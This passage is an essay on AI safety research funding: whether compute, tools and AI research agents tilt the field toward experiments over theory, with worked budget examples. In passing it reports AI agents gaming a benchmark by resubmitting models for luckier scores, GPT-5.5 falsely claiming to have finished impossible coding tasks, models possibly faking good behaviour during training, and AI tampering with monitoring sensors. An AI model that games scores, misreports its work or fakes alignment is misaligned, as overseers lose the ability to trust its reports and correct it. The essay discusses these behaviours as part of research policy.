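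A compute fund could also produce much better evidence than these comparisons. If it has more good applicants than places, it could choose at random among those of similar quality and record what the winners and losers study over the next few years. Any consistent difference in their topics would be caused by the computing time. The lottery would have to include applicants from several agendas, and like any open call, it would miss people who need no computing time.

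## Whether funding infrastructure is a bet against conceptual work

Compute, hosted models and software libraries do little for conceptual work, so critics see funding them as a bet against it, whatever the funder intends. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, the AI company Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service, to support safety research on open-weight models. The company suggests topics such as making models better at cyber defence without making them much better at attack, and it welcomes any safety project that more credits would speed up. Theorists may apply, but they would usually have no use for the credits.

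Critics also worry that if the field rewards visible results, and tools make some results much easier to produce, researchers working on harder questions may leave even if nobody cuts their funding.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

John Wentworth gives the best-known version of this worry in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He assumes that most AI safety researchers are streetlighting, or working on problems because they are easy, and tries to explain why.

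He imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly decides that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure how much his work helps humanity survive.

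Wentworth points out that, under this model, the easy problems could still be the right ones, but the field would fill up with them whether or not they were.

Selection doesn't explain why newcomers drift toward easy problems before anyone has judged their work. Wentworth explains this drift through a third researcher, Carol, who "flinches away". She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, which would make some problems undetectable. She wonders whether anyone could solve this without relying on the sensors at all. Within seconds she sees that she has no idea where to start, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks there is little point in arguing with her, because she will find another justification.

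Wentworth blames recruitment for much of this and doesn't mention tools. He thinks too many people enter the field through effective altruism clubs at universities, and that progress on the core problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. But good tools would strengthen the selection he describes. A well-made library might let Bob get results in weeks, while Alice would have as little to show as before. Carol would also have more easy projects to turn to. Removing the tools would narrow the gap but not close it, because Bob's problem would still be easier.

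Alice's and Bob's real agendas have turned out differently from what the story suggests. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of Arb Research, lists nine papers and posts on extracting latent knowledge and six on debate from the year to November 2025, so the supposedly hopeless problem produced slightly more. However, the review describes the latent knowledge agenda as decoding what a model's activations represent, which researchers can do by experiment. Wentworth could reply that this is exactly the easier version that Carol went back to. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute funds complexity theory about methods like debate, so that agenda now has a theoretical side.

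### Tractability and the field's newcomers

LessWrong, the forum where Wentworth published, invites readers to review old posts. One reviewer scored Wentworth's post −4 and argued that much of what it calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability, meaning how much progress a given amount of work is likely to bring. Suppose that solving problem A would reduce risk ten times as much as solving problem B, but a year's work is fifty times as likely to solve B. The expected reduction in risk from a year spent on B is then five times that from a year spent on A.

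Wentworth would probably reject the first number. He thinks that if B is not a bottleneck, solving it does almost nothing to help align AI systems much smarter than people, however tractable it is. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether partial progress counts, and a funder cannot settle it by comparing the agendas' productivity.

The same reviewer says that Wentworth got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people in the MATS mentoring programme, but gives no figures. If the reviewer is right, the recruitment explanation is much weaker, but the story of Alice and Bob is unaffected because it applies to people of any ability.

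Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied that most work in any field is poor and that a few people do good work anyway. He thought at least 90% of papers at a leading machine learning conference did nothing to bring general AI closer, yet AI advanced alarmingly fast. Wentworth answered that his complaint was about which work becomes popular, not how much of it is bad. Gao pointed out that popularity had been a poor guide in AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on how language models improve with scale.

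Gao's comparison is encouraging, but supporters of larger models eventually won the argument because those models visibly worked better. An unpopular safety agenda may not have such visible results.

Theorists disagree about Wentworth's argument. He praised ILIAD, a conference for theoretical alignment research, as a place where people did not flinch. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, called blanket dismissals of mainstream research silly and named sparse autoencoders and debate as worthwhile. He considers mathematical research neglected and possibly crucial, and expects it to prove useful by engaging with quite ordinary empirical work. Another commenter agreed that mainstream research is valuable but thought an extra researcher would now do more good working on theory, because so few people do. That argument is more useful to a funder than Wentworth's because it doesn't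 depend on believing that most of the field is wasting its time.

### Ngo and "marginalist" safety work

A similar argument began in December 2025, after Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained its turn from ambitious interpretability to practical tasks. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected to the team's emphasis on having the most impact within about ten years. He argued that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. He thought a generation of safety researchers had developed a "marginalist" mindset, and that large parts of the field were no longer attempting work that could solve misalignment.

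Rohin Shah, also at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe marginal improvements can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. Nanda agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, and said a search for a new paradigm might bring larger gains or waste a lot of time. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejected the label for his own work, because he was making ambitious plans to deal with nearly all the problems.

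Ngo then conceded that "marginalist" had combined two complaints. One was that some people had stopped trying to make AI systems more aligned and were mainly producing evidence to persuade politicians. The other was that some people were still trying, but as engineers, by improving whatever worked. He wanted more scientific work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance that a method would succeed. Shah answered that most people would call much of the "engineering" science, and he still expected it to reduce risk substantially. Ngo was unsure whether a lot of it helped or did harm.

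In the exchange, Ngo was willing to call two areas robustly good, agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability. Agent foundations is conceptual and needs few of the usual tools, while mechanistic interpretability needs nearly all of them. Wentworth also made an exception for interpretability, telling Gao that it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had ten times as long as it seemed to have. So two prominent critics of the field's priorities have no general objection to experiments on existing models. They might welcome a service such as NDIF, which helps researchers study model internals, but object to a testing platform that cost the same.

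One participant replied to Ngo that curiosity had also driven most of the AI progress that now worries people, so a funder should hesitate before paying researchers simply to follow it.

### How to calculate the bet

A funder can work out what they are betting on when they fund infrastructure by treating it as a set of grants. Suppose a hypothetical platform costs $10 million, and interpretability accounts for 70% of its use, evaluations for 25% and theory for 5%. Funding the platform is then like granting $7 million to interpretability, $2.5 million to evaluations and $0.5 million to theory.

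Now suppose the funder has $20 million in total and wants 40% to go to interpretability, 40% to evaluations and 20% to theory. Direct grants have to make up the difference.

| Agenda | Wanted | Provided by the platform | Direct grants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $8 million | $7 million | $1 million |
| Evaluations | $8 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Theory | $4 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million |

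More generally, suppose agenda i should get a share t_i of the total budget B and accounts for a share u_i of the use of a platform costing P. The direct grant it needs is

g_i = t_i B − u_i P

If the funder spent the whole $20 million on two such platforms, theory would get $1 million, a quarter of what the funder wanted. A large enough platform can also make the intended split impossible, because a platform costing about $11.4 million already gives interpretability its full $8 million, and above that the formula gives it a negative direct grant. A funder who cares about the balance should therefore choose the size of the platform and the direct grants together.

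### Why use is a poor measure of benefit

Each research agenda's share of a platform's use depends on whether the platform counts processor hours or projects. One team training sparse autoencoders can use more processor time than hundreds of teams running short tests, so interpretability might account for 70% of the processor hours but only 40% of the projects.

Usage records also don't show what would have happened without the platform. A university group with its own cluster might have run the same experiment a month later, in which case the platform saved it a month. A theorist who spends a few hours on the platform testing a conjecture on a small model would barely appear in the records, but might otherwise have spent a year trying to prove something false.

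Research infrastructure can also benefit people who never log in to it. Adam Shai, a researcher who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, thinks applying ideas to a concrete model or experiment is one of the main ways researchers check whether they are fooling themselves. Theorists can read other people's experiments to check their own ideas. Now that AI systems prove theorems, some theorists may also need a lot of computing power themselves.

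The calculation also assumes that a dollar spent on the platform is worth a dollar in grants, but funders usually share infrastructure because it is worth more. If it is worth three dollars, the $10 million platform is equivalent to grants of $21 million, $7.5 million and $1.5 million to the three agendas. If the funder splits the other $10 million equally between evaluations and theory, the agendas end up with the equivalent of $21 million, $12.5 million and $6.5 million.

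Theory now has 16% of the total, less than the 20% the funder wanted, but it has $2.5 million more than it would have had if the funder had made only grants. To restore the 40/40/20 split, the funder would have to shrink the platform to about $6.2 million. Interpretability would lose about $8 million of support, evaluations would gain less than half a million, and theory would be no better off. When infrastructure is very efficient, keeping theory's share constant can greatly reduce support for another agenda without helping theory.

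### Where people and money go

The Arb Research review is the closest thing to a census of technical AI safety. Its counts for individual agendas add up to 772 outputs.

| Part of the field | Outputs listed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models' behaviour | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs, people and institutions | 62 | 8% |
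| Using AI to supervise or align AI | 25 | 3% |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% |

Theory's true share could be higher. Some work on systems of many AIs is game theory or political philosophy, and some work on safety by construction aims at mathematical guarantees. Even if everything in both categories counted as conceptual, the total would be 18%. Arb Research also warns that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", which leaves out people who have spent a year thinking but have not yet written a paper. Some outputs may appear under more than one heading.

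Sparse coding, the category that includes sparse autoencoders, had 44 outputs and agent foundations had 10, in a year when Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

The review's staffing figures are rougher. It estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on adjusting models' behaviour by training on their outputs, mainly in the teams that prepare companies' models for release. The companies pay for most of this work because they need it for their products, and would do so whatever charities and governments funded.

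The field once leaned toward theory, or at least people complained that it did. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when the field had about 300 researchers, says that many of them were "doing blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". Models have since become far more capable, and companies have hired large safety teams. Those changes would have moved the field toward experiments even without shared libraries and compute grants.

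Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the area. It spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to an analysis in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. An earlier Open Philanthropy call awarded $15.7 million to "projects working with deep learning systems", and the recipients included David Bau, who now directs NDIF. The call offered grants rather than computing time, but a theorist whose project involved no deep learning still could not have qualified. Rules about who may apply can favour experiments more strongly than any infrastructure does.

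The Alignment Project gives theory a much more prominent place. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* starts with five areas of theory: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. In its first round the fund chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent in 2024.

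In one project, Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour would change if its designers could make it forget. In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. The theory should make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce, but they need substantial computing power to test whether it works at scale. Ganguli was also among the interpretability researchers in the deep learning call, so at least some people move between the two kinds of funding.

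The announcement gives no total for theory, and Arb Research doesn't compile funding figures. Someone could estimate the split from the Alignment Project's list of awards, though projects such as Silverstein and Ganguli's would be hard to classify.

The Alignment Project may also be a brief exception. The UK AI Security Institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026 but later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that British public money also supports mathematics through the Safeguarded AI programme, which funds teams in category theory and formal verification.

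### Whether infrastructure displaces theory

Companies often donate their own products. If Amazon had not given the Alignment Project computing credits, it would probably not have given theorists the same amount in cash. The same is likely true of Thinking Machines and its Tinker credits. Such donations add to total funding without taking any from theory, although they make experiments relatively more attractive.

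The situation is different when a charity pays for infrastructure from its general AI safety budget, because every dollar spent on processors could have paid for something else. Theory loses money if the funder was choosing between the two, but not if it had already supported every theoretical proposal it thought good enough. Funders could make it much clearer which is the case by publishing how many strong proposals they rejected in each area for lack of money. A high number of rejected theory proposals would be a good reason to buy less computing time and make more grants for theory.

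Theory may also be short of people. In the choice model at the start, the agenda that received no help returned to its original size once the field had grown by about 79%. Arb Research estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, so this would take a little over three years. But tools keep improving, and if they make experiments easier each year, the agenda without help has to keep catching up.

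Counting theory papers from year to year would show whether theory has shrunk. The annual reviews don't yet provide comparable counts. They had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, but the reviewers say the increase reflects a more thorough search as well as a larger field. Applying the 2025 search to earlier years would make the counts comparable.

Infrastructure might even increase the money available for theory. Oldenziel thinks alarming demonstrations of what AI models can do have probably influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays. If such demonstrations help persuade governments to start funds like the Alignment Project, some of the money goes to economists and complexity theorists who had no part in them.

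### Forums, workshops and time

Conceptual researchers have their own infrastructure, including forums where they can publish ideas that do not suit a conference paper and get criticism of them. One such forum is LessWrong, which is run by a nonprofit called Lightcone Infrastructure.

The dispute over Wentworth's post is an example of this criticism. Critics answered within days, Wentworth narrowed some of his claims in reply, and reviewers returned to the post a year later. One wrote that they had paid it little attention at first but now found its description of flinching insightful, and gave the post +4. Delayed reviews suit conceptual work because an argument may look better or worse after a year of new evidence. They also cost far less than a cluster of processors.

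Forums are not neutral between ideas either. The reviewer who gave the post −4 suspected that it had received 328 points mainly because it was provocative. A careful proof may attract few readers, and a technical definition even fewer. If funders use a forum to find promising theorists, they may end up favouring people who write exciting posts.

Workshops help people who would otherwise have nobody nearby to talk to. Wentworth says that physicists who understand the hard parts of alignment tend to see immediately how to approach them, and that the people at ILIAD were making progress and wanted to talk to each other. He would like more such events and a community largely separate from the rest of the field, so that its members are not constantly rewarded for easier work. The risk of separation, which Shai's remark about experiments makes clear, is that a group that hears few outside objections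 can become very confident in ideas that do not work.

Ngo also puts a lot of weight on culture. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he wrote in 2026 that the most productive places, such as early LessWrong and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, strongly encouraged unusual thinking. He had come to doubt that Resolution, an organisation that aims to solve alignment, would do the same. He worried that it might mainly hire people for research directions others had already defined.

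Time is harder to get than a place to talk. In the *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), cleverhack covers funded ways for outsiders to enter the field and expects participants to finish "having done real work". One recent addition, Anthropic's residency for established technical leaders, lasts between six weeks and six months. That is long enough for a well-chosen experiment, but Alice gave up on her problem after a few months of work.

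The timing of reviews also matters, as another invented example shows. Suppose 50 people start on an easy problem and 50 on a hard one. In any six months, each person on the easy problem has an 80% chance of producing a result a funder can recognise, and each person on the hard problem has a 20% chance. A funder who reviews everyone every six months and drops anyone without a new result will have about 20 people left on the easy problem after two years and probably nobody on the hard one. A funder who asks for one result in two years will keep all or nearly all of the people on the easy problem and about 30 of those on the hard one.

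With long fellowships, the second funder pays for all 100 people throughout, including about 20 who find nothing. The example also assumes that everyone on the hard problem keeps the same chance of success, but Alice may have been right that she had none. A funder could reduce the waste by asking fellows to explain every few months what they have ruled out and why. An expert can judge that explanation even without a positive result. Recipients of Alignment Project grants have something close to this, because the UK AI Security Institute can provide an experienced researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. For a mathematician new to alignment, these discussions are probably more useful than computing time.

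### When an empirical tilt is a good bet

Whether the field should lean toward experiments depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Chris Olah drew a graph of how people with different views spread their probability over several levels of difficulty. The levels include trivial, building the steam engine, the Apollo programme and settling P versus NP, which had by then been unsolved for about half a century.

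Engineers improved the steam engine for decades by building engines and seeing what went wrong, and much of the theory came later. Tools that make experiments cheaper are well worth funding if alignment is like that. But if it is like P versus NP, more experiments of the current kind may achieve little without a new idea.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has moved toward seeing the problem as easier. *Best practices already exist* quotes him as saying that he once expected misalignment to require fundamental insights, but that the situation now feels more like having a known list of things to do. If he is right, the field mostly needs people and equipment to do them.

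Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is less confident. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he writes that alignment would be no harder than building the steam engine if developers only had to train away bad behaviour that they could easily detect. He thinks difficulty on the level of the Apollo program is still very possible because the hard parts have not arrived. People can still read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable. Once models do things too complicated for people to judge, developers will lose the reliable feedback that trial and error depends on. The hard parts had still not arrived as of 2026. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman.

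Hubinger worries most about training AI systems on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Such training could reward them for gathering resources and influence, and a system with goals of its own would have a reason to fake good behaviour during training. In early 2024 he gave this a 20–25% chance of being a catastrophic problem. By late 2025 he thought developers had done too little training of this kind for the problem to appear.

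Most of the work Hubinger recommends is empirical, despite these worries. He wants interpretability because it may expose the reasoning of a model that has learned to behave well in tests. He also wants "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can practise on a case where they know the answer. Both need compute and software. So a person can think alignment is very hard and still want a lot of shared infrastructure, as long as lessons from artificial cases carry over to real ones. Whether they do is partly a conceptual question, because someone has to judge which features of the artificial case matter.

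A last invented example shows how beliefs about difficulty affect the choice. The values represent how much good an extra million dollars would do at each level, in arbitrary units.

| Difficulty | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability | Value of empirical work | Value of conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 40% | 10% | 3 | 1 |
| Apollo | 40% | 30% | 4 | 3 |
| P versus NP | 20% | 60% | 0 | 2 |

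Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives the optimist 2.8 for empirical work and 2.0 for conceptual work. The pessimist gets 1.5 and 2.2. So the optimist should spend the next million on experiments and the pessimist should spend it on theory, even though they agree about how useful each kind of work would be at every level.

Neither the optimist nor the pessimist should spend everything on one side, because the best projects usually get money first. Suppose each doubling of the money for either kind of work adds a fixed amount of value, given for each kind by the totals in the table. The best split is then proportional to those totals, which gives conceptual work about 42% of the optimist's money and 59% of the pessimist's. To justify giving theory only 8%, its share of the outputs in the Arb Research review, a funder would have to think it about an eleventh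 as valuable as everything else combined. Some funders may well think so, or may find that theory needs less money because theorists are cheap to support, but they should be able to say which reason applies.

In the easiest cases, the problem may not be a lack of either kind of research. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, a reply to Hubinger, argues that people could still fail to solve a problem of that difficulty if governments and AI developers do not take the risk of extinction more seriously. Better test suites might help persuade them, but the results would help only if somebody with authority acted on them.

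Funders can also change their minds as evidence about the problem's difficulty arrives, but it is easier to add experiments later than to add theory. A funder who has spent too little on experiments can buy computing time within weeks. If the funder instead discovers in 2028 that the field needed more theory, they will have to find people who already have years of mathematical training and then give them time to understand the problem.

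## Whether AI research agents favour problems that can be scored

Until recently, AI safety's shared tools could speed up research but not carry it out. AI agents can now read the literature, propose a method, run the experiment and write it up, and anyone who can pay for the computing time can use them. This makes them a new kind of research infrastructure, one that may make some agendas cheaper to pursue than others. Agents have done best at training bad behaviour out of models and at proving theorems, where a program can check whether they have succeeded.

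### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which the researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in documents.

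Each fault had three to five public benchmarks. The score for a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to a perfect 1. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If an agent closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the geometric mean would be 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%.

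Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions did not count.

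The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and audits with Petri found less bad behaviour in almost every case. Agents that optimised only one benchmark, rather than several, did not find methods that generalised.

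Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison between agents and people favoured the agents. An agent team's result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the top one would score about 8 points too high. Anthropic's most striking figures, 85% of the gap closed on deception by agents and 20% by people, also compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal.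 The agents did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. A funder could run five agents for the full 48 hours for $960, excluding the cost of the processors that trained the models. Paying one researcher for eight hours to produce a single untested idea would cost $1,200.

Human ideas did not help the agents much either. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups scored about equally well. However, people had already chosen what the score would measure.

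### How the score shapes the work

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. They contrasted these faults with "hard-to-supervise" problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, the problem Alice gave up on in Wentworth's story. They also thought scored problems were safer to automate, since an agent's mistakes are less likely to slip past flawed human judgment. They wrote that agents "have nothing to hill-climb against" where no benchmark exists. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

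Anyone can use the harness, the software that runs the agents, for free, so access to it is fairly neutral. But as with Inspect, a user needs a model and a way to score it, and someone still working out what to measure has no way to score one.

In some of the later experiments, the score came from Petri. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, and closed 65% of the gap. Anthropic's full alignment training had closed 72% in the released version. People who use Petri to audit a finished model can disagree with its criteria and read the transcripts, but when agents train a model to do well on those criteria, any mistake in the criteria can be trained into the model.

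People can sometimes turn a vague problem into one that agents can score. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes agents working on how to supervise AI systems more capable than people, which nobody can test directly yet. Researchers had already invented a substitute, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and trains a stronger model. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 90% when it learns from correct answers but 80% when it learns from the weak model, then the strong model has recovered 20 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, or 67%. Anthropic reported that the agents did better than human researchers when they had this kind of score to work with. But people had supplied the analogy with human supervision, and the score doesn't measure how good that analogy is.

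The agents also tended to follow the existing literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a published technique, and for power seeking 95% came from one family of methods. This tendency could reinforce whatever a field already favours, especially if thousands of researchers use the same few models. But users can change this default. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a judge model considered novel, the winning methods were much more unusual and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In Petri audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. The judge had rated the human ideas as slightly less novel than the agents' ordinary ones, so it isn't clear that people explore more widely than the agents.

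### Cheap proofs

Agents have become at least as useful for mathematics as for experiments, because a computer can check a proof, so they don't only add to the advantage that experimental agendas already have. Lean, a proof assistant, verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. Its results are more dependable than benchmark scores, because submitting a wrong proof again doesn't change the result. In Chen's study, the monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by submitting the same model again in the hope of a luckier score.

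On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture and a proof of the sunflower conjecture. The Hirsch conjecture concerns polyhedra, many-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It held that the number of edges needed to get from any corner to any other grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. The sunflower conjecture is about patterns in collections of sets. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the Hirsch result without reading the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls leading an open online collaboration on the Hirsch conjecture in 2010. Kalai led another on the sunflower conjecture in 2015–16.

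Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI spent less than $2,000 solving each of ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. That figure leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, so the average cost per solved problem may be considerably higher. By October, *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) listed 103 groups of results from an OpenAI model in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields, and marked which had Lean proofs. A Lean-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

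This weakens the critics' argument that funders prefer experiments because they can't judge theory. A funder who can't follow a proof can now use Lean to check whether it is correct, although not whether the theorem matters. The critics also argued that theorists gain little from computing credits, but this is no longer true of those who use agents to prove theorems.

### Agents in alignment theory

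The startup Resolution, which works on singular learning theory, has already used agents in this way. The theory is about how the shape of a model's loss landscape (how its error changes as its weights change) affects what it learns. It relies on resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, which shows that shapes with sharp points and crossings can be turned into smooth ones.

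*Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how a Resolution researcher had agents translate this theorem into Lean. The researcher and the agents first wrote a short plan that people could follow and a 112-page plan that split the existing proof into small steps. One agent then directed others that worked out the mathematics in ordinary notation, wrote Lean, or checked that the work was on track. They produced about 600,000 lines in around a week, for an estimated $135,000.

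Resolution has since used the resulting library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and says this is helping it understand how to shape what models learn. The library gives theorists a shared resource comparable to a collection of sparse autoencoders. It will help most with theories that use the same mathematics, so it could steer theorists toward singular learning theory. The agents formalised a theorem that mathematicians had understood for decades, whereas using singular learning theory to make models safer is a much less settled problem.

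Funders are also encouraging researchers to restate alignment problems mathematically, and agents can work on the problems that are successfully restated. AISI's research agenda for the Alignment Project proposes using learning theory to "frame alignment problems in more tractable terms", for example by proving when a training method must fail.

### Checkable and not yet well-posed problems

The divide between empirical and conceptual work may therefore matter less than whether anyone can check the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks "crisp" if they have clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if they don't. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are both crisp. Carlsmith's classification, which groups mathematics with experimental science, fits AI agents well but is less useful for grants of computing resources.

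| | A program can check the answer | People have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Reduce sycophancy on a set of benchmarks | Decide whether a deliberately misaligned model resembles a real danger |
| Theory | Prove or disprove a stated theorem | Decide whether a definition of agency captures what matters |

Some questions are clear but can't be checked. For example, whether a model will sabotage its developers next year has a definite answer, but nobody can safely find out by giving the model the chance. For other problems, researchers do not yet know what would count as a solution. Someone has to find the right concepts before agents can work on these problems the way they work on proofs.

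The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, went through this process with an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a formal version, "so that we can at least ask whether or not it's true".

ARC's version is about reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n zeros and ones into another string of the same length without losing information. When n = 10, about a million input strings end in ten zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a one in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is around 1,000, so a circuit with none is an outrageous coincidence. The conjecture is that every circuit with no such cases has a fairly short explanation that a fast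 program can check, and that for 99% of random circuits the program accepts no explanation.

An AI system could now look for a proof or a counterexample. If it found a counterexample, people would still have to decide whether Gowers was wrong or ARC had chosen the wrong formal version. ARC calls its version only a "best attempt". Lean can't settle this, because a proof assistant cannot guarantee that a formal statement means what the mathematician intended, as Naskrecki explains in *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

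The Hirsch conjecture had a similar gap between the formal question and the practical one. Researchers cared about it largely because of the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimisation problems that, in theory, moves along the edges of a polyhedron from corner to corner. The disproof rules out a guarantee that this idealised method always finishes in polynomial time. But Huiberts points out that the smallest counterexample has around 10^(10^19) dimensions, and that real software uses many tricks the conjecture doesn't cover. People who work on optimisation can accept this gap because they see every day that their software works. In alignment, a proof about the wrong definition could give people false confidence in a dangerous system.

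Faster proofs could still indirectly make forming new concepts more attractive. Suppose a theorist needs 6 months to find a good definition and 18 months to prove something useful with it. If agents cut the proof stage to 1 month, the whole project takes 7 months instead of 24. The theorist can also see sooner what follows from a definition, and discard it if it is bad.

But the people who find good definitions may not get the credit. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes an unpublished paper whose real innovation was its language, especially two definitions. One of them later helped him solve a classical problem, and it was the solution that raised his standing among mathematicians. If AI safety funders reward theorems in the same way, proofs that are easy to produce will draw theorists toward questions that someone has already stated formally.

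### Help with argument and exposition

Agents can also help with work that no program can check. They can explain an unfamiliar field, look for gaps in an argument, suggest counterexamples and turn rough notes into a readable draft. Carlsmith has found language models useful for thinking through conceptual questions. Resolution's researcher wrote both plans with agents before any formal work began, and every agent in Chen's study had to explain in writing why its method might work.

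Bowkis and colleagues agree that models already do some fuzzy tasks well, including writing. They say developers can train models to write well because people can tell good writing from bad. They worry about tasks where human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding which research directions to support or what a set of experiments implies about a model's safety. Training on human approval for these tasks can teach a model to make the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Models also sometimes misreport their work when they can't complete a task. On one test, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. Someone can catch a false claim like this by running the code, but there is no equivalent test for a confident, mistaken argument about the nature of agency.

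Good individual results can still lead to a bad conclusion. Suppose ten papers by agents each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in 10 million. If all ten relied on a single assumption with a 10% chance of being false, that chance would be at least 10%. Agents with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions, so somebody has to notice which assumptions their papers have in common.

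The evidence on conceptual work is mostly personal experience, and none of it is as systematic as Chen's comparison with 28 researchers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes from a finished research project too recent to be in their training data, and comparing how well agents and people continue the work. They also suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, to see which kinds of AI assistance help non-experts reach the right answer. These tests could show whether agents help people reason about problems whose answers somebody already knows. They would be less useful for testing whether agents can come up with a concept that no expert has thought of, because the experts would have no answer to compare it with.
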